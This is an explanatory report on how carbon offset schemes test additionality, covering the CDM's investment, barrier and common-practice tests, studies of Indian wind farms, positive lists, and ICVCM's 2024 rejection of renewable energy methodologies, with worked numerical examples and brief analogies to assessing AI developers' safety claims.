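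Investment comparison analysis ranks the project against other ways of producing the same output. Suppose a company could build an efficient coal plant that generates power at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour or an ordinary one that generates it at 5 cents. The efficient plant passes the test because the ordinary one is cheaper, even if both would make money. Developers of efficient fossil-fuel power stations often use this method, but few others do.

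Most developers use benchmark analysis, which compares the project's return with a benchmark, the minimum return that would make such an investment attractive. The calculation discounts future income, because investors prefer money now to money later. For a project that costs C and then earns R a year for T years, the net present value at a discount rate r is:

NPV = −C + R/(1+r) + R/(1+r)² + … + R/(1+r)ᵀ

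At a discount rate of 10%, for example, $11 million received a year from now is worth $10 million today. A project's internal rate of return is the discount rate at which its net present value is zero. When the benchmark is the discount rate, a project whose internal rate of return is below the benchmark has a negative net present value, so both measures lead to the same conclusion.

The developer can base the benchmark on government bond rates plus a risk premium, on the returns that lenders and investors require for similar projects, or on an official figure. It can use its own internal benchmark only if no other company could carry out the project, as when a factory upgrades its own equipment, and only if it has applied the same benchmark to similar projects before. These limits stop a company from passing the test just by claiming that it never accepts a return below 20%. But as a result,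 the test usually uses the return a typical investor would require, which may be higher or lower than the return required by the company that made the decision.

In China, 99% of the wind projects that Cames and colleagues examined used the official 8% benchmark. Among hydropower projects, 71% used a 10% benchmark and the rest used 8%. Cames and colleagues could not establish whether either benchmark matched what investors required.

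### A wind farm just below its benchmark

A hypothetical wind farm costs $100 million to build and earns $11 million a year for 20 years, after running costs. The benchmark rate of return is 10%. Carbon credits would add $0.6 million a year.

| Forecast | Net income per year | Net present value at 10% | Internal rate of return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without credits | $11.0 million | −$6.4 million | 9.1% |
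| With credits | $11.6 million | −$1.2 million | 9.8% |
| Without credits, income 10% higher | $12.1 million | +$3.0 million | 10.4% |

The farm passes as additional because its return without credits is only 9.1%, below the 10% that the test assumes investors need. But the credits do not explain the decision to build it, since they raise the return only to 9.8%, which an investor who insisted on 10% would also turn down. If the company goes ahead, it may expect a higher income than it has forecast, or it may have reasons unrelated to profit. The company might also have been willing to accept 9.8% but not 9.1%, though nothing in the test supports that explanation.

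In 2005 the CDM Executive Board decided that developers had to show that a project was unattractive without credits, but not that credits would make it attractive. Early versions of the Board's additionality tool had included a step on the "impact of the CDM", which many developers took to require showing both, but the Board later removed it. Most developers still report a project's return with credits.

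A small change in the forecast would reverse the verdict. The farm reaches 10% if it earns about $11.75 million a year, 7% more than the developer says. Until a turbine reaches its maximum output, the power it generates rises with the cube of the wind speed, so wind 2% faster would produce about 6% more power. The developer has measured the wind at the site and negotiated with the turbine supplier, and knows much more about both than the certifier does. An AI developer that called a safety measure unprofitable would also be relying on forecasts that outsiders could not easily check.

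### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis is meant to catch results this fragile. The developer repeats the calculation with different assumptions, and the project passes only if it remains unattractive across a realistic range. CDM guidelines require developers to vary any item that makes up more than 20% of total costs or revenues, and they commonly test changes of up to 10%.

The invented farm should fail at this stage, because 10% more income raises its return to 10.4%. Its developer can avoid failing by arguing that such an increase is unrealistic. In a random sample of registered projects, Cames and colleagues found that nearly all developers dismissed even the standard 10% variations as implausible, although comparable projects often differed by that much.

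None of the sampled developers changed two important assumptions at once. The invented farm's return would be about 9.8% if it cost 5% less to build or earned 5% more, and 10.5% if both were true. A developer that tested the changes separately could report that the farm stayed below the benchmark each time.

The Article 6.4 mechanism keeps sensitivity analysis. After questions arose about what counts as a "reasonable" variation, a draft of UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, the mechanism's own version of the test, set a default drawn from the CDM's approach, with room for exceptions.

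### How developers chose their figures

Developers became more open about their calculations over time. In a review of early projects, fewer than half gave detailed figures for costs and revenues. Of the 29 projects that Cames and colleagues examined, nearly all of them registered later, more than 80% did. In more than 80% of their reports, certifiers also confirmed that they had checked at least some of the key assumptions.

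Openness lets others repeat the arithmetic, but the inputs may still be wrong. Some developers reported giving lenders a different investment analysis from the one they submitted to the CDM. Unlike Verra and the Climate Action Reserve, the CDM did not require developers to declare that their information was true.

Cames and colleagues also found a suspicious pattern in the returns that Chinese wind developers reported. Most farms had a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. With credits, very few fell just below the 8% benchmark, while many landed just above it. Companies may never have built or registered the farms that credits could not lift to 8%. But the developers of about 70 farms with returns of only 4% to 6% reached the benchmark by assuming credit prices as high as €17, when the median across all registered projects was €10. In Vietnam, more than half of the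 hydropower projects examined would have missed their benchmarks at a credit price of €10.

This is good evidence that some developers chose convenient numbers. It does not show that they cheated on the investment test, because the test leaves out credit income. To pass, a developer has to make the project's return without credits look low. Assuming a high credit price only makes the credits look more important. And until 2010, the typical price developers assumed followed the market fairly closely.

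### How much difference credits make

If credits barely change a project's return, they probably did not affect whether it went ahead. Ecometrica's *Investment Additionality in the CDM* (2010) measures the gain in return from credits across 222 registered projects. For 26% of them, credits added less than two percentage points. Landfill gas and biogas projects had much larger median gains than wind and hydropower projects.

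Cames and colleagues later found the same contrast in a much larger set of projects. The table gives average returns from one of the two databases they used.

| Project type | Number of projects | Return without credits | Return with credits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coal mine methane | 70 | 2.1% | 29.5% |
| Landfill gas | 183 | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| Hydropower | 1,753 | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Wind | 2,162 | 7.1% | 9.7% |
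| Solar | 154 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

These figures come from the developers' own documents, so the stated returns without credits may be too low. They are also based on credit prices far above those of 2016, when Cames and colleagues published their study. Both problems make it less likely that credits determined whether the wind, hydropower and solar projects were built.

For projects that save energy, the fuel savings are usually worth far more than the credits. At average 2010 prices in industrialised countries, cutting one tonne of carbon dioxide saved about $150 in fuel if the project used less natural gas, and $37 if it used less coal. A credit for the same tonne would have sold for perhaps €10 to €15.

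Cames and colleagues describe this as a problem of signal and noise. Credits raise the invented wind farm's return by less than 0.8 points, while a 10% error in its income changes the return by about 1.4, so an assessor cannot tell whether the credits made the difference. Carbon Market Watch's *Additionality* reports that Lex de Jonge, the former head of the CDM Executive Board, told a Board meeting that credits often had no decisive influence on large investments, including coal plants, large dams, mass transit and anything costing more than $50 million.

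Ecometrica proposes that credits should have to raise a project's return by a minimum amount, for example two percentage points. The CDM would reject projects below the minimum unless their developers could prove additionality another way. The invented farm would need credits worth about $1.6 million a year to qualify, instead of $0.6 million. This minimum would exclude many doubtful projects, but a large gain does not prove that a project needed credits. Credits could raise a project's return from 15% to 25% when the company would have built it for 15%.

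### What the 85% figure covers

Cames and colleagues relied heavily on these differences in return when they gave 85% of the projects they covered a low combined rating for additionality and measurement. They rated another 13% medium and only 2% high. These three groups accounted for 73%, 20% and 7% of the credits that the projects could supply between 2013 and 2020.

The ratings apply to types of project, with some distinctions by methodology, rather than to individual projects. Wind and hydropower account for about 4,400 of the roughly 4,800 projects rated low. The headline finding is therefore mainly a judgment about those two technologies, and some of the individual wind farms and dams may well have needed credits.

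The share of additional projects could be well above 2%. The 2% consists of 111 projects that destroy industrial gases, either nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants or HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. It excludes landfill gas projects, which Cames and colleagues thought very likely to be additional, because they doubted the projects' baselines.

As the CDM grew, it also came to depend more on projects with income besides credits, for which the investment test is least reliable. Projects with no other income made up about two thirds of the CDM's portfolio in 2007, measured in credits, but less than a quarter of the potential supply for 2013 to 2020.

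### Indian wind farms that went ahead without credits

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) identified projects that did not need credits by comparing them with unregistered projects instead of estimating rates of return. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had CDM registration. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one built in the same state and year that was no larger, no windier and no closer to a grid connection.

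Farms in the same state and year received the same tariff and faced similar costs. If a developer was willing to build a worse farm without credits, a better one should also have been worth building without them. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received CDM support. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without support ten miles away at Surajbari. The Surajbari site would yield about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

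Calel and colleagues found at least one such comparison for 257 of the 476 registered farms, or 54%. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits, about 27 million out of 53 million. UN records lacked the number of credits for about half of all the registered farms, so Calel and colleagues estimated the missing numbers from the farms' size. The method misses any farm that would have gone ahead anyway but had no worse unregistered farm to compare it with, so if the method's assumptions hold, the true share of farms that would have gone ahead anyway is probably higher than 54%.

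The most important assumption is that larger farms are better investments. When Calel and colleagues compared only farms of almost the same size, the share fell from 54% to 10%, partly because matches were harder to find. They defend the assumption with evidence that planning costs are largely fixed, so a large farm costs less per megawatt. But without credits, a company might have built a smaller farm. To allow for this, they count each farm's capacity only up to the size that a worse unregistered farm had already reached, which reduces the total from 27 million credits to about 8 million.

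Calel and colleagues could find no wind farm for about 200 approved applications, perhaps because the projects were unprofitable even with credits. Only 6.8% of these projects would have counted as obviously better than an unregistered farm, compared with 54% of the approved projects that developers built. This difference also supports using size, wind and distance to judge profitability, although developers may have built some of the missing farms in a form that was hard to recognise.

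Calel and colleagues also compared the CDM's choices with a lottery among the same wind farms. In more than 99% of random draws, the lottery gave fewer credits than the CDM did to farms that clearly did not need them. This result is less secure than the finding that such farms were common. The lottery did better only 59% of the time when the researchers compared only farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, and 28% of the time when they counted only part of each farm.

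"Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?" extrapolates from Indian wind farms to the whole Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) and estimates 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. That figure deserves little weight, because a landfill flare whose only income is from offset credits is a very different investment from a wind farm, which also sells electricity.

The findings concern the CDM's whole approval process, not just the investment test. *Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* (2007) covers 52 Indian projects registered by May 2006 and reports that only a third of them included an investment analysis. Some of the earlier wind farms may never have been subject to the test.

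### Other reasons to invest

Companies do not invest only for the return, which is a common defence of projects that look profitable without credits. *Defining investment additionality for CDM projects* (Langrock, Michaelowa and Greiner, 2000) proposed a minimum risk-adjusted rate of return as the main criterion. It also suggested criteria for obstacles that are hard to express in money, such as whether the country already had similar privately financed projects.

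The defence is sound as far as it goes, but it also weakens the case for projects that pass the test. If a government builds dams for energy security, a return below the benchmark does not show that the dams needed credits. A factory may choose a gas boiler over a cheaper coal one because gas is more flexible. Cames and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most fundamental criticism of the investment test, and the hardest to prove or disprove.

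Hidden obstacles could explain why some registered farms in India needed help despite their better sites. Calel and colleagues found no significant difference between registered and unregistered farms in road access, rough terrain or nearby bank branches. They then used a much stricter comparison that required the unregistered farm to be at most half as large and half as windy, and at least twice as far from the grid. Registered farms with more than 5 million credits still met it. A hidden obstacle would have to be very large to outweigh these advantages.

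Another doubt is that a developer might have built an unregistered farm by mistake or for publicity. When Calel and colleagues required two worse unregistered farms instead of one, 31% of registered farms still qualified, accounting for 14 million credits.

### The cost of a stricter test

A stricter test would reject some projects that really need credits. Suppose another $100 million wind farm earns $11.35 million a year, a return of 9.5%. Credits worth $0.6 million a year would raise the return to about 10.2%, above the benchmark. Ecometrica's two-point minimum would still exclude the farm, and if its developer's forecast were accurate, the emission cuts would be lost.

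Little evidence suggests that the CDM's tests were strict enough to cause many such losses. Its Executive Board approved over 95% of registration requests. Most rejections came earlier, when host countries decided which projects to support. Calel and colleagues traced 124 unsuccessful Indian applications to wind farms that developers built anyway, so refusing credits to those farms did not prevent any emission cuts. But they could not trace farms that nobody built, and any good projects lost to rejection would be among those.

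The selection also favoured the wrong farms. Of the 124 farms that applied unsuccessfully, 43% would have counted as obviously better than an unregistered farm, compared with 54% of registered farms. Calel and colleagues attribute this largely to India's national authority. It wanted the projects that would contribute most to development, so it preferred large farms in windy places, which needed credits least.

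A small forecasting error could change the right decision for the farm with the 9.5% return. If its income were 3.5% higher than the developer forecast, it would reach 10% without credits. It would then be built anyway, so rejecting it would lose no emissions reductions and approving it would only create empty credits.

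## The barrier and common-practice tests

A project can look profitable and still not go ahead because nobody in the region can repair the equipment or no bank will lend for it. CDM developers may therefore argue that a project is additional by citing such barriers, its finances, or both. Developers of large projects must then also pass a common-practice test, in which they count the similar plants that companies have built without credits.

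### What a barrier argument has to show

In barrier analysis, the developer names an obstacle that would have stopped the project without credits. The Clean Development Mechanism's additionality tool gives examples: similar projects have gone ahead only with grants, private investors avoid the country because of its credit rating, the region lacks trained workers or a gas pipeline, or the technology is much more likely to fail there than the alternatives. Developers of small projects can also cite custom, called "prevailing practice".

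Suppose a factory must replace a worn-out boiler and can buy one that burns coal or one that burns farm waste. Technicians for coal boilers are easy to find, but nobody nearby can maintain the waste-burning boiler. The shortage of skills rules out the cleaner boiler and leaves the coal one available, as the test requires. At least one alternative must remain open because the developer is claiming that something dirtier would have happened instead. If no bank would lend to the factory, it could buy neither boiler, and there would be no reason to think that it would have burned coal.

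Credits must also overcome the obstacle. The factory's claim makes sense if it would spend its credit income on training technicians. If it could not find anyone to train, credits would not help, and the project would fail the test. But the tool does not specify how much credits must help. Cames and colleagues give the example of a wind farm at risk from severe sandstorms. Its developer would need to explain why a particular sum in credits makes that risk acceptable. Developers often skipped this step, and certifiers often did not check it.

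Under the additionality tool, developers must support a claimed barrier with at least one item from a list that includes legislation, statistics, market data and the written opinions of independent experts. Anecdotes alone are not enough. The 2012 version of the UNFCCC's combined tool adds the developer's own board minutes, letters and feasibility studies to the list, so a developer could apparently support its claim with only its own documents.

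### Early claims and the 2009 guidelines

*Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* found that nearly all of its 52 projects relied on barriers, but only half of them identified any alternatives. Of the 19 projects it examined more closely, only a third used independent data.

*Assessing the additionality of CDM projects* (Schneider, 2009) draws on what appears to be the same sample of 93 registered projects as Öko-Institut's earlier study. Schneider found that barrier analysis was highly subjective and hard to validate, and that key assumptions often lacked credible documents. Every investment faces some obstacle, so a developer could usually name a real one, and a certifier had no good way to tell whether it would have stopped the project. According to Cames and colleagues, some people in the market claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered by citing barriers.

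Many market participants doubted that projects depended on credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Additionality criteria back on the Board's agenda* reports a 2007 survey in which 71% of respondents agreed that many CDM projects would go ahead without registration, and 86% agreed that credit income was often "the icing on the cake". These are opinions about the market as a whole, so they are weak evidence about any one project.

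Governments asked the CDM Executive Board to make its tests more objective and suggested quantifying barriers. In late 2009, the Board adopted UNFCCC's *Guidelines for objective demonstration and assessment of barriers*. Under the guidelines, if money can remove a barrier, the developer must include the cost of removing it in the investment analysis. The developer must also show how credits reduce each remaining barrier enough for the project to go ahead.

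Suppose the $100 million wind farm from the investment test earned $12.5 million a year, but the country had no technicians for its turbines. Before the guidelines, the developer could have presented this shortage as a barrier without mentioning the farm's profits. Under the guidelines, the developer must calculate the cost of a foreign maintenance crew, say $0.5 million a year. That lowers the farm's return from 10.9% to 10.3%, which is still above the 10% benchmark, so the shortage does not make the farm additional. UNFCCC's *Proposal for an enhanced barrier test for project activities* raises the same doubt about highly profitable projects, whose income without carbon credits may already be enough to overcome the barrier.

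After this change, developers largely stopped relying on barriers alone. Cames and colleagues estimate that about 24% of projects registered before 2010 used barrier analysis without investment analysis, compared with only 1–2% of later ones. These figures are rough because they rely on a sample of 30 projects to correct the totals in a database. The database put the share at 38% before 2010 and 10–14% afterwards, but the sample showed that many of the supposed barrier arguments were actually investment analyses. The timing suggests that the guidelines caused the fall, although certifiers may also have become stricter.

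Cames and colleagues recommend removing barrier analysis from the CDM's tools. They accept that obstacles can stop profitable projects, but where nobody can put a price on the obstacle, they would check how widely companies already use the technology. If a lack of technicians stops factories from buying waste-burning boilers, few factories should have them without credits.

### Counting comparable plants

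An activity is common practice if it is so widespread among comparable companies that it probably needs no extra incentive. The CDM has required large projects to pass a common-practice test since 2004, as a check on the investment or barrier argument. At first, developers could dismiss similar projects by pointing to "essential distinctions", and the rules did not clearly define "similar" or "distinct". In 2011 the Board introduced a formula for most types of project, though not for industrial gases, transport or forestry.

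UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015) sets out the current version. The developer starts with plants whose capacity is within 50% of the project's, which for a 400-megawatt power station means 200 to 600 megawatts. The plants must be in the same country, make a comparable product and already be operating. They must also apply the same broad type of measure, such as a switch of fuel or technology. If the project is a technology switch, they must also use the same fuel.

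The developer then removes every plant that has CDM registration or is applying for it. The number left is Nall, and Ndiff is the number of those that use a different technology from the project's. The share that use a similar technology is:

F = 1 − Ndiff/Nall

The project is common practice, and therefore not additional, if F is greater than 0.2 and Nall − Ndiff is greater than 3. This means that more than a fifth of the comparable plants, and at least four of them, use a similar technology.

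For example, a company plans a cement plant with an efficient kiln. The country has 20 comparable plants without credits, and 14 of them use a different kind of kiln. F is 1 − 14/20, or 0.3, and six plants are similar, so the project fails. Another country has 10 comparable plants, and 8 of them use a different kind of kiln. F is exactly 0.2 and only two plants are similar, so the same project passes.

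Because a technology must meet both conditions to count as common practice, a widely used one can pass the test in a small market. Cames and colleagues point out that if three of a country's four plants use a technology, its share is 75%, yet a fifth plant using it would not count as common practice.

The fuel condition can matter more than the thresholds. The 2012 version of UNFCCC's combined tool compared a project with every plant that supplied the same product. A wind farm in a country with 100 comparable power plants, 15 of them wind farms, would have had an F of 0.15 and passed. Under the 2015 tool, the developer compares it only with the 15 wind farms, and it passes only if at least 12 of them count as different. The rule evidently remained unclear to some users. In 2023 UNFCCC listed one clarification on how to interpret Nall and another on separating power plants by energy source.

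### How developers can narrow the group

A developer can limit the comparison to one province if it justifies an "essential distinction" between that province and the rest of the country. It can also classify a plant as different because of its size, the subsidies or laws in force when its owners invested, or a unit cost that differs by at least 20%.

In the cement example, the project would pass if the company compared itself only with plants in its own province, and the province had eight of the 20 plants, three of them with the efficient kiln. F would rise to 0.375, but three similar plants are too few to fail the project. The project would also pass if the company kept the comparison nationwide but showed that two of the six similar plants had unit costs 20% higher than its own. Ndiff would then rise from 14 to 16, and F would fall to 0.2.

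| Comparison | Nall | Ndiff | Similar plants | F | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Whole country | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.3 | Fails |
| Company's province only | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | Passes |
| Whole country, two plants reclassified by cost | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | Passes |

The cost rule is particularly odd here because the company's plant is cheaper than the two it has excluded, which makes it more likely that the company would have built the plant anyway.

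In a sample of 30 projects, Cames and colleagues found that 24, including all 11 Chinese wind farms and all three Indian ones, limited the comparison to an area smaller than the country. Developers mostly argued that electricity tariffs, natural resources and labour costs varied between provinces. Cames and colleagues reply that China has had a national tariff scheme for wind since 2009. Its four rates vary with the strength of the wind, so a difference in tariff between two provinces does not show that investors face different policies. This objection is weaker for farms whose owners invested before 2009, when Chinese officials still set tariffs project by project, and a third of the sampled projects had registered before 2010.

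Narrowing the region may sometimes be justified, but the evidence for it was poor. Two thirds of the developers in the sample cited public documents such as energy statistics, which contained nothing about differences in tariffs or labour costs. None of the certifiers evaluated the claims about investment conditions, and in nine cases the certifier repeated what the developer had written.

The limits on size can also produce arbitrary groups. A wind farm with 20 one-megawatt turbines is comparable only with farms of 10 to 30 megawatts, so a farm with 40 of the same turbines falls outside the group even though it uses the same technology. Cames and colleagues would have each methodology define a sensible range for its type of project, and would not allow comparisons within a single province. Anyone judging whether a safety measure is common among AI developers would likewise have to decide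 which developers to compare.

### Why credited projects do not count

Suppose companies in the country with 10 cement plants, two of which have the efficient kiln, build 40 more plants with that kiln, and all 40 earn credits. The kiln is now in 42 of the 50 plants, so F would be 0.84 if the test counted every plant. But the test leaves out the 40 new ones, so F is still 0.2 and the next plant passes too. The test excludes a plant as soon as it applies for credits, before anyone has decided whether it needs them.

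This often determined the result. Cames and colleagues sampled 30 projects, and the developers of only three found any similar plant outside the CDM. Nine developers argued that their own plants could not be viable without credits because every comparable plant had credits or was seeking them. They assumed that the other plants needed their credits. Calel and colleagues gave good reason to doubt this when they found that many registered Indian wind farms were better investments than unregistered ones.

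Leaving credited projects out of the count can still make sense. If credits led every landfill in a country to install a flare, flaring would be universal but would still depend on credits, its only income. Counting those flares would make new ones ineligible because the scheme had worked. But wind farms may become cheaper as companies build more of them, and leaving out the credited ones can then make it harder to see when new ones no longer need credits.

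Cames and colleagues would therefore count credited projects when testing for common practice, unless the methodology for a project type makes an exception. They also mention a proposal by the campaign group International Rivers to count each project after three years of full operation. A fixed delay is simpler, but it would eventually disqualify the flares along with the wind farms.

Even a test that counts credited projects can miss a technology that is spreading quickly. Power stations last for decades, so wind might supply 1% of a country's electricity but make up a large share of the plants under construction. Cames and colleagues suggest measuring a technology's share of both existing plants and recent investment, and treating it as common practice if either is high. They also want thresholds that suit each sector. Gold Standard's *Common Practice Analysis* (2025) moves in this direction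 by setting the threshold according to the maturity of the technology.

### First-of-its-kind projects

The first project of its kind in a country is the opposite of common practice, and it automatically counts as additional. Developers originally argued this as part of barrier analysis, and early UNFCCC guidance for small projects interpreted it very loosely. A project could be "among the first of its kind" in its technology, location, sector, type of investor or market.

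The later rule is stricter. No operating plant in the area may supply the same product with the same technology, and plants with credits apparently count. The developer cannot cite differences in cost or investment conditions to distinguish its project from existing plants, and must accept a single crediting period of at most ten years. A project that qualifies skips the investment, barrier and common-practice tests. Under the additionality tool it also skips the legal test, which the combined tool keeps.

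The exemption makes some sense because the first company to try a technology takes risks that later ones can avoid. But a project can be first without needing credits. Cames and colleagues observe that a country's first aluminium plant would always qualify, even if it used the same technology as aluminium plants everywhere else. A change of fuel can also count as a new technology. If a country's power stations all burned light fuel oil, the first to burn natural gas would seem to qualify, even though the same equipment can burn both fuels.

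A CDM panel proposed relaxing the rule in 2022. UNFCCC's *Ensuring the consistency in definitions of market penetration metrics and thresholds* would let a project qualify if its technology had reached no more than 2.5% of its target market, a figure taken from a 1962 theory of how innovations spread. A developer would then gain from a wide comparison group instead of a narrow one. If 30,000 households in a country have biogas stoves, that is 3% of the million households with enough animal manure and land to use one, which is above the limit, but only 0.6% of all five million households. The panel's definition would require developers to use the smaller group. UNFCCC's *Additionality of first-of-its-kind project activities* (2015) was still the active version in February 2026.

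## Approving or rejecting whole project types

A regulator can study a type of project once and apply the same answer to every applicant, instead of judging projects one at a time. The first-of-its-kind exemption is similar because it relies on a fact about the market instead of the project's own finances.

### How class rules work

A positive list names project types that count as additional without individual testing. The CDM's list for large projects includes solar farms and offshore wind farms that supply the grid. They qualify only while their technology makes up no more than 2% of the host country's grid capacity, or no more than 50 megawatts in total. In a country with 10,000 megawatts of grid capacity, solar stays on the list until it passes 200 megawatts.

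The CDM also has simplified rules for very small projects. A renewable power plant of up to 5 megawatts counts as additional if, for example, it is in a country the UN classes as least developed. The main reason is cost. A 5-megawatt solar plant might save 7,000 tonnes a year, which at $5 a credit would bring in $35,000. An investment analysis and a certifier's review of it could use up most of the first year's income.

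A performance benchmark is a level of emissions that a project must beat to earn credits, unlike the benchmark in the investment test, which is a rate of return. The CDM's 2001 rules allow a baseline equal to the average emissions of the top-performing 20% of similar projects from the previous five years. If companies built ten cement plants in that time and the best two emit an average of 0.70 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, a new plant that emits 0.65 tonnes earns 0.05 credits per tonne of cement, and one that emits 0.75 earns nothing. A scheme that also treats beating the benchmark as proof of additionality assumes that no company would build such a clean plant without credits, which is wrong if the cleanest kiln is also the cheapest.

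A standardized baseline applies to a whole sector of a country's economy and can also determine which technologies are additional. Under guidelines that the CDM Executive Board adopted in 2011, the analyst ranks a sector's technologies from dirtiest to cleanest and adds up their shares of output until the total reaches 90%, or 80% in a few sectors such as household energy. The technology that brings the total to that threshold sets the baseline.

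For example, old kilns make 60% of a country's bricks and emit 0.5 tonnes per thousand bricks. Improved kilns make 32% and emit 0.3 tonnes, and modern kilns make 8% and emit 0.2 tonnes. Old and improved kilns together make 92% of the bricks, which passes the 90% threshold, so the baseline is the improved kilns' 0.3 tonnes. Modern kilns count as additional if they cost more than the others or face a barrier. They then earn 0.1 credits per thousand bricks, instead of the 0.3 they would earn if the old kilns were the baseline.

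### How the errors differ

Testing each project is expensive, and applicants can influence the result by choosing favourable assumptions. A positive list approves whole project types, so a wind developer cannot get onto it by lowering its wind forecast. The developer also knows before investing whether the farm will qualify, which can make credits more effective because uncertain income is less likely to change a decision. But rules for whole project types still leave a temptation to adjust the figures. Under the CDM, the host country's authority submits the standardized baseline, and a generous one brings more credits to the country's own companies.

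The main weakness of a class rule is that it admits every non-additional project in the class. Suppose 100 solar farms of equal size apply each year, and 10 would go ahead without credits. Five years later, solar panels are cheaper and 60 of the 100 would go ahead without credits, but nobody has revised the list. The table compares the list with an imaginary project test that catches half of the non-additional farms and wrongly rejects a tenth of the additional ones.

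| Rule | Additional farms approved | Non-additional farms approved | Share of credits that are empty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive list, first year | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Project test, first year | 81 | 5 | 6% |
| Positive list, five years later | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Project test, five years later | 36 | 30 | 45% |

In the first year, the project test keeps out five non-additional farms but also nine that needed credits, so approving the whole class through the list is better unless an empty credit does nearly twice as much harm as a lost one. Five years later, the test keeps out 30 non-additional farms and only four that needed credits. But 45% of the credits it approves are still empty, so the regulator may prefer to exclude the whole class. That would prevent 60 farms from earning empty credits, but it would also deny credits to the 40 that needed them.

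A threshold such as the CDM's 2% removes a technology from the list as it spreads, but it measures existing capacity, not cost. Solar may take years to reach 2% after it becomes the cheapest source of power in a country, and until then every new solar farm qualifies. A regulator with a list of AI safety measures presumed to go beyond planned practice would have to keep revising it for the same reason.

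However, older projects that were additional remain so after the technology gets cheaper. Ninety of the first-year farms needed credits when their owners decided to build, and a later fall in the price of solar panels doesn't change that.

### The 2024 decision on renewable energy

The largest recent decision on a whole project type came from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent non-profit that sets a quality standard for carbon credits. A credit can carry ICVCM's Core Carbon Principles (CCP) label only if ICVCM has approved both the scheme that issued it and the methodology behind it. In August 2024, ICVCM announced in *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®* that eight renewable energy methodologies used by Verra and Gold Standard had failed the additionality requirement.

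| Methodology | What it covers | Versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ACM0002 | Renewable electricity for the grid | 21.0 and below |
| AMS-I.D. | Renewable electricity for the grid | 18.0 and below |
| ACM0006 | Electricity and heat from biomass | 16.0 and below |
| ACM0018 | Biomass plants that produce only electricity | 6.0 and below |
| AM0036 | Biomass in heating equipment | 7.0 and below |
| AM0072 | Geothermal heating of buildings | 3.0 and below |
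| AMS-I.L. | Renewable electricity for rural communities | 4.0 and below |
| AMS-I.A. | Electricity that users generate themselves | 19.0 and below |

The decision affected about 236 million unretired credits, or 32% of the voluntary market. Unretired credits are those that no buyer has yet taken out of circulation to support a claim. The Council had approved methodologies covering only about 27 million credits. Owners could still sell renewable energy credits, but without the label. Climate Home News' *Renewable-energy carbon credits rejected by high-integrity scheme* named Audi, Shell and Total among the companies that favoured such offsets. The market had already shrunk by almost a quarter since its 2022 peak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carbon Market Faces Upheaval as 32% of All Credits Fail Test* (2024).

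Five years earlier, in 2019, Verra and Gold Standard had stopped accepting new grid-connected projects in this class outside the least developed countries, as Climate Home News reported, but existing projects continued to produce credits. Gold Standard also made an exception for some countries where a technology made up less than 5% of grid capacity, according to MSCI's *Renewable-Energy Carbon Credits Losing Steam* (2024). Unlike the 2019 rules, the Council's decision also affected existing projects by denying their credits the label.

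### Why the methodologies failed

ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Renewable Energy* (2024) accepts that some renewable energy projects may be additional even in a group that is largely competitive without carbon income. But the Council objected that the existing methodologies could not reliably show which ones. It noted that five CDM tools did not always require enough evidence. These include project tests, such as the main additionality tool and the combined tool, and class rules, such as the positive lists and the rules for very small projects.

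The Council also doubted how the methodologies calculated emission reductions. A wind farm's credits depend on the grid emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide the grid's other power stations emit per unit of electricity. The Council thought some of the permitted ways of calculating this factor were not cautious enough. It raised the same concern about "suppressed demand", a concept that lets developers calculate the baseline from the energy poor households would use if they could get it, which can be far more than they use now.

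The Council assesses methodologies, not individual projects, so its decision treated good and bad projects alike. MSCI, which rates projects individually, gave 78% of renewable energy projects less than three out of five for integrity, compared with 30% of other projects. These scores cover more than additionality, but they suggest that rejecting all renewable projects would exclude some good ones (the 22% that scored three or more), and that approving all other projects would let in some bad ones (the 30% that scored below three).

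### The cost to poorer countries

The cost of renewable energy has fallen sharply but unevenly, which is the best reason to object to a single worldwide decision. The Council itself recognised that high upfront costs and other barriers still make renewable projects difficult to build in many places. Its chair, Annette Nazareth, said that many of the least developed countries struggle to attract the investment they need to move away from fossil fuels. A developer in one of these countries could fairly complain that its project had lost the label because of doubts about wind farms in China or India. The rejected methodologies also covered rural electrification and household systems, which often have a stronger case for needing support than a large wind farm does.

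The Council could have defined the class more narrowly, as it did in the same announcement for projects that repair leaks in gas pipelines. It approved that methodology only in lower-middle-income and least developed countries, and for only one crediting period, because it expected governments to regulate leaks eventually. The time limit addresses the problem of an ageing list. Verra then applied the label to 23.4 million credits from such projects.

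The Council also approved some landfill gas methodologies, but limited projects that generate electricity to 10 megawatts. This fits the earlier evidence that landfill projects depend heavily on credits, especially when they have no electricity to sell.

A similar exception for renewable energy in the poorest countries would have saved some good projects. But the Council objected to weak evidence, and the investment analysis for a wind farm in a poor country can be unreliable too. The exception would have been easier to defend if the Council had been willing to presume additionality there, as the CDM does for very small projects. Instead, it asked the crediting schemes to write better methodologies that reflect differences between countries.

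### The revised methodology

Verra published new additionality tools in October 2024 and used them in VMR0017, a revision of the main rejected methodology for grid-connected power. ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions* reports that the Council approved VMR0017 with a condition. The decision is dated 30 April 2026, 21 months after the Board rejected the earlier version.

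The new methodology requires a project to pass legal, investment and common-practice tests. ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Renewable Energy* (2026) notes that developers can no longer rely on barrier analysis. The common-practice test must also account for how many comparable plants companies have built recently, as Cames and colleagues had recommended.

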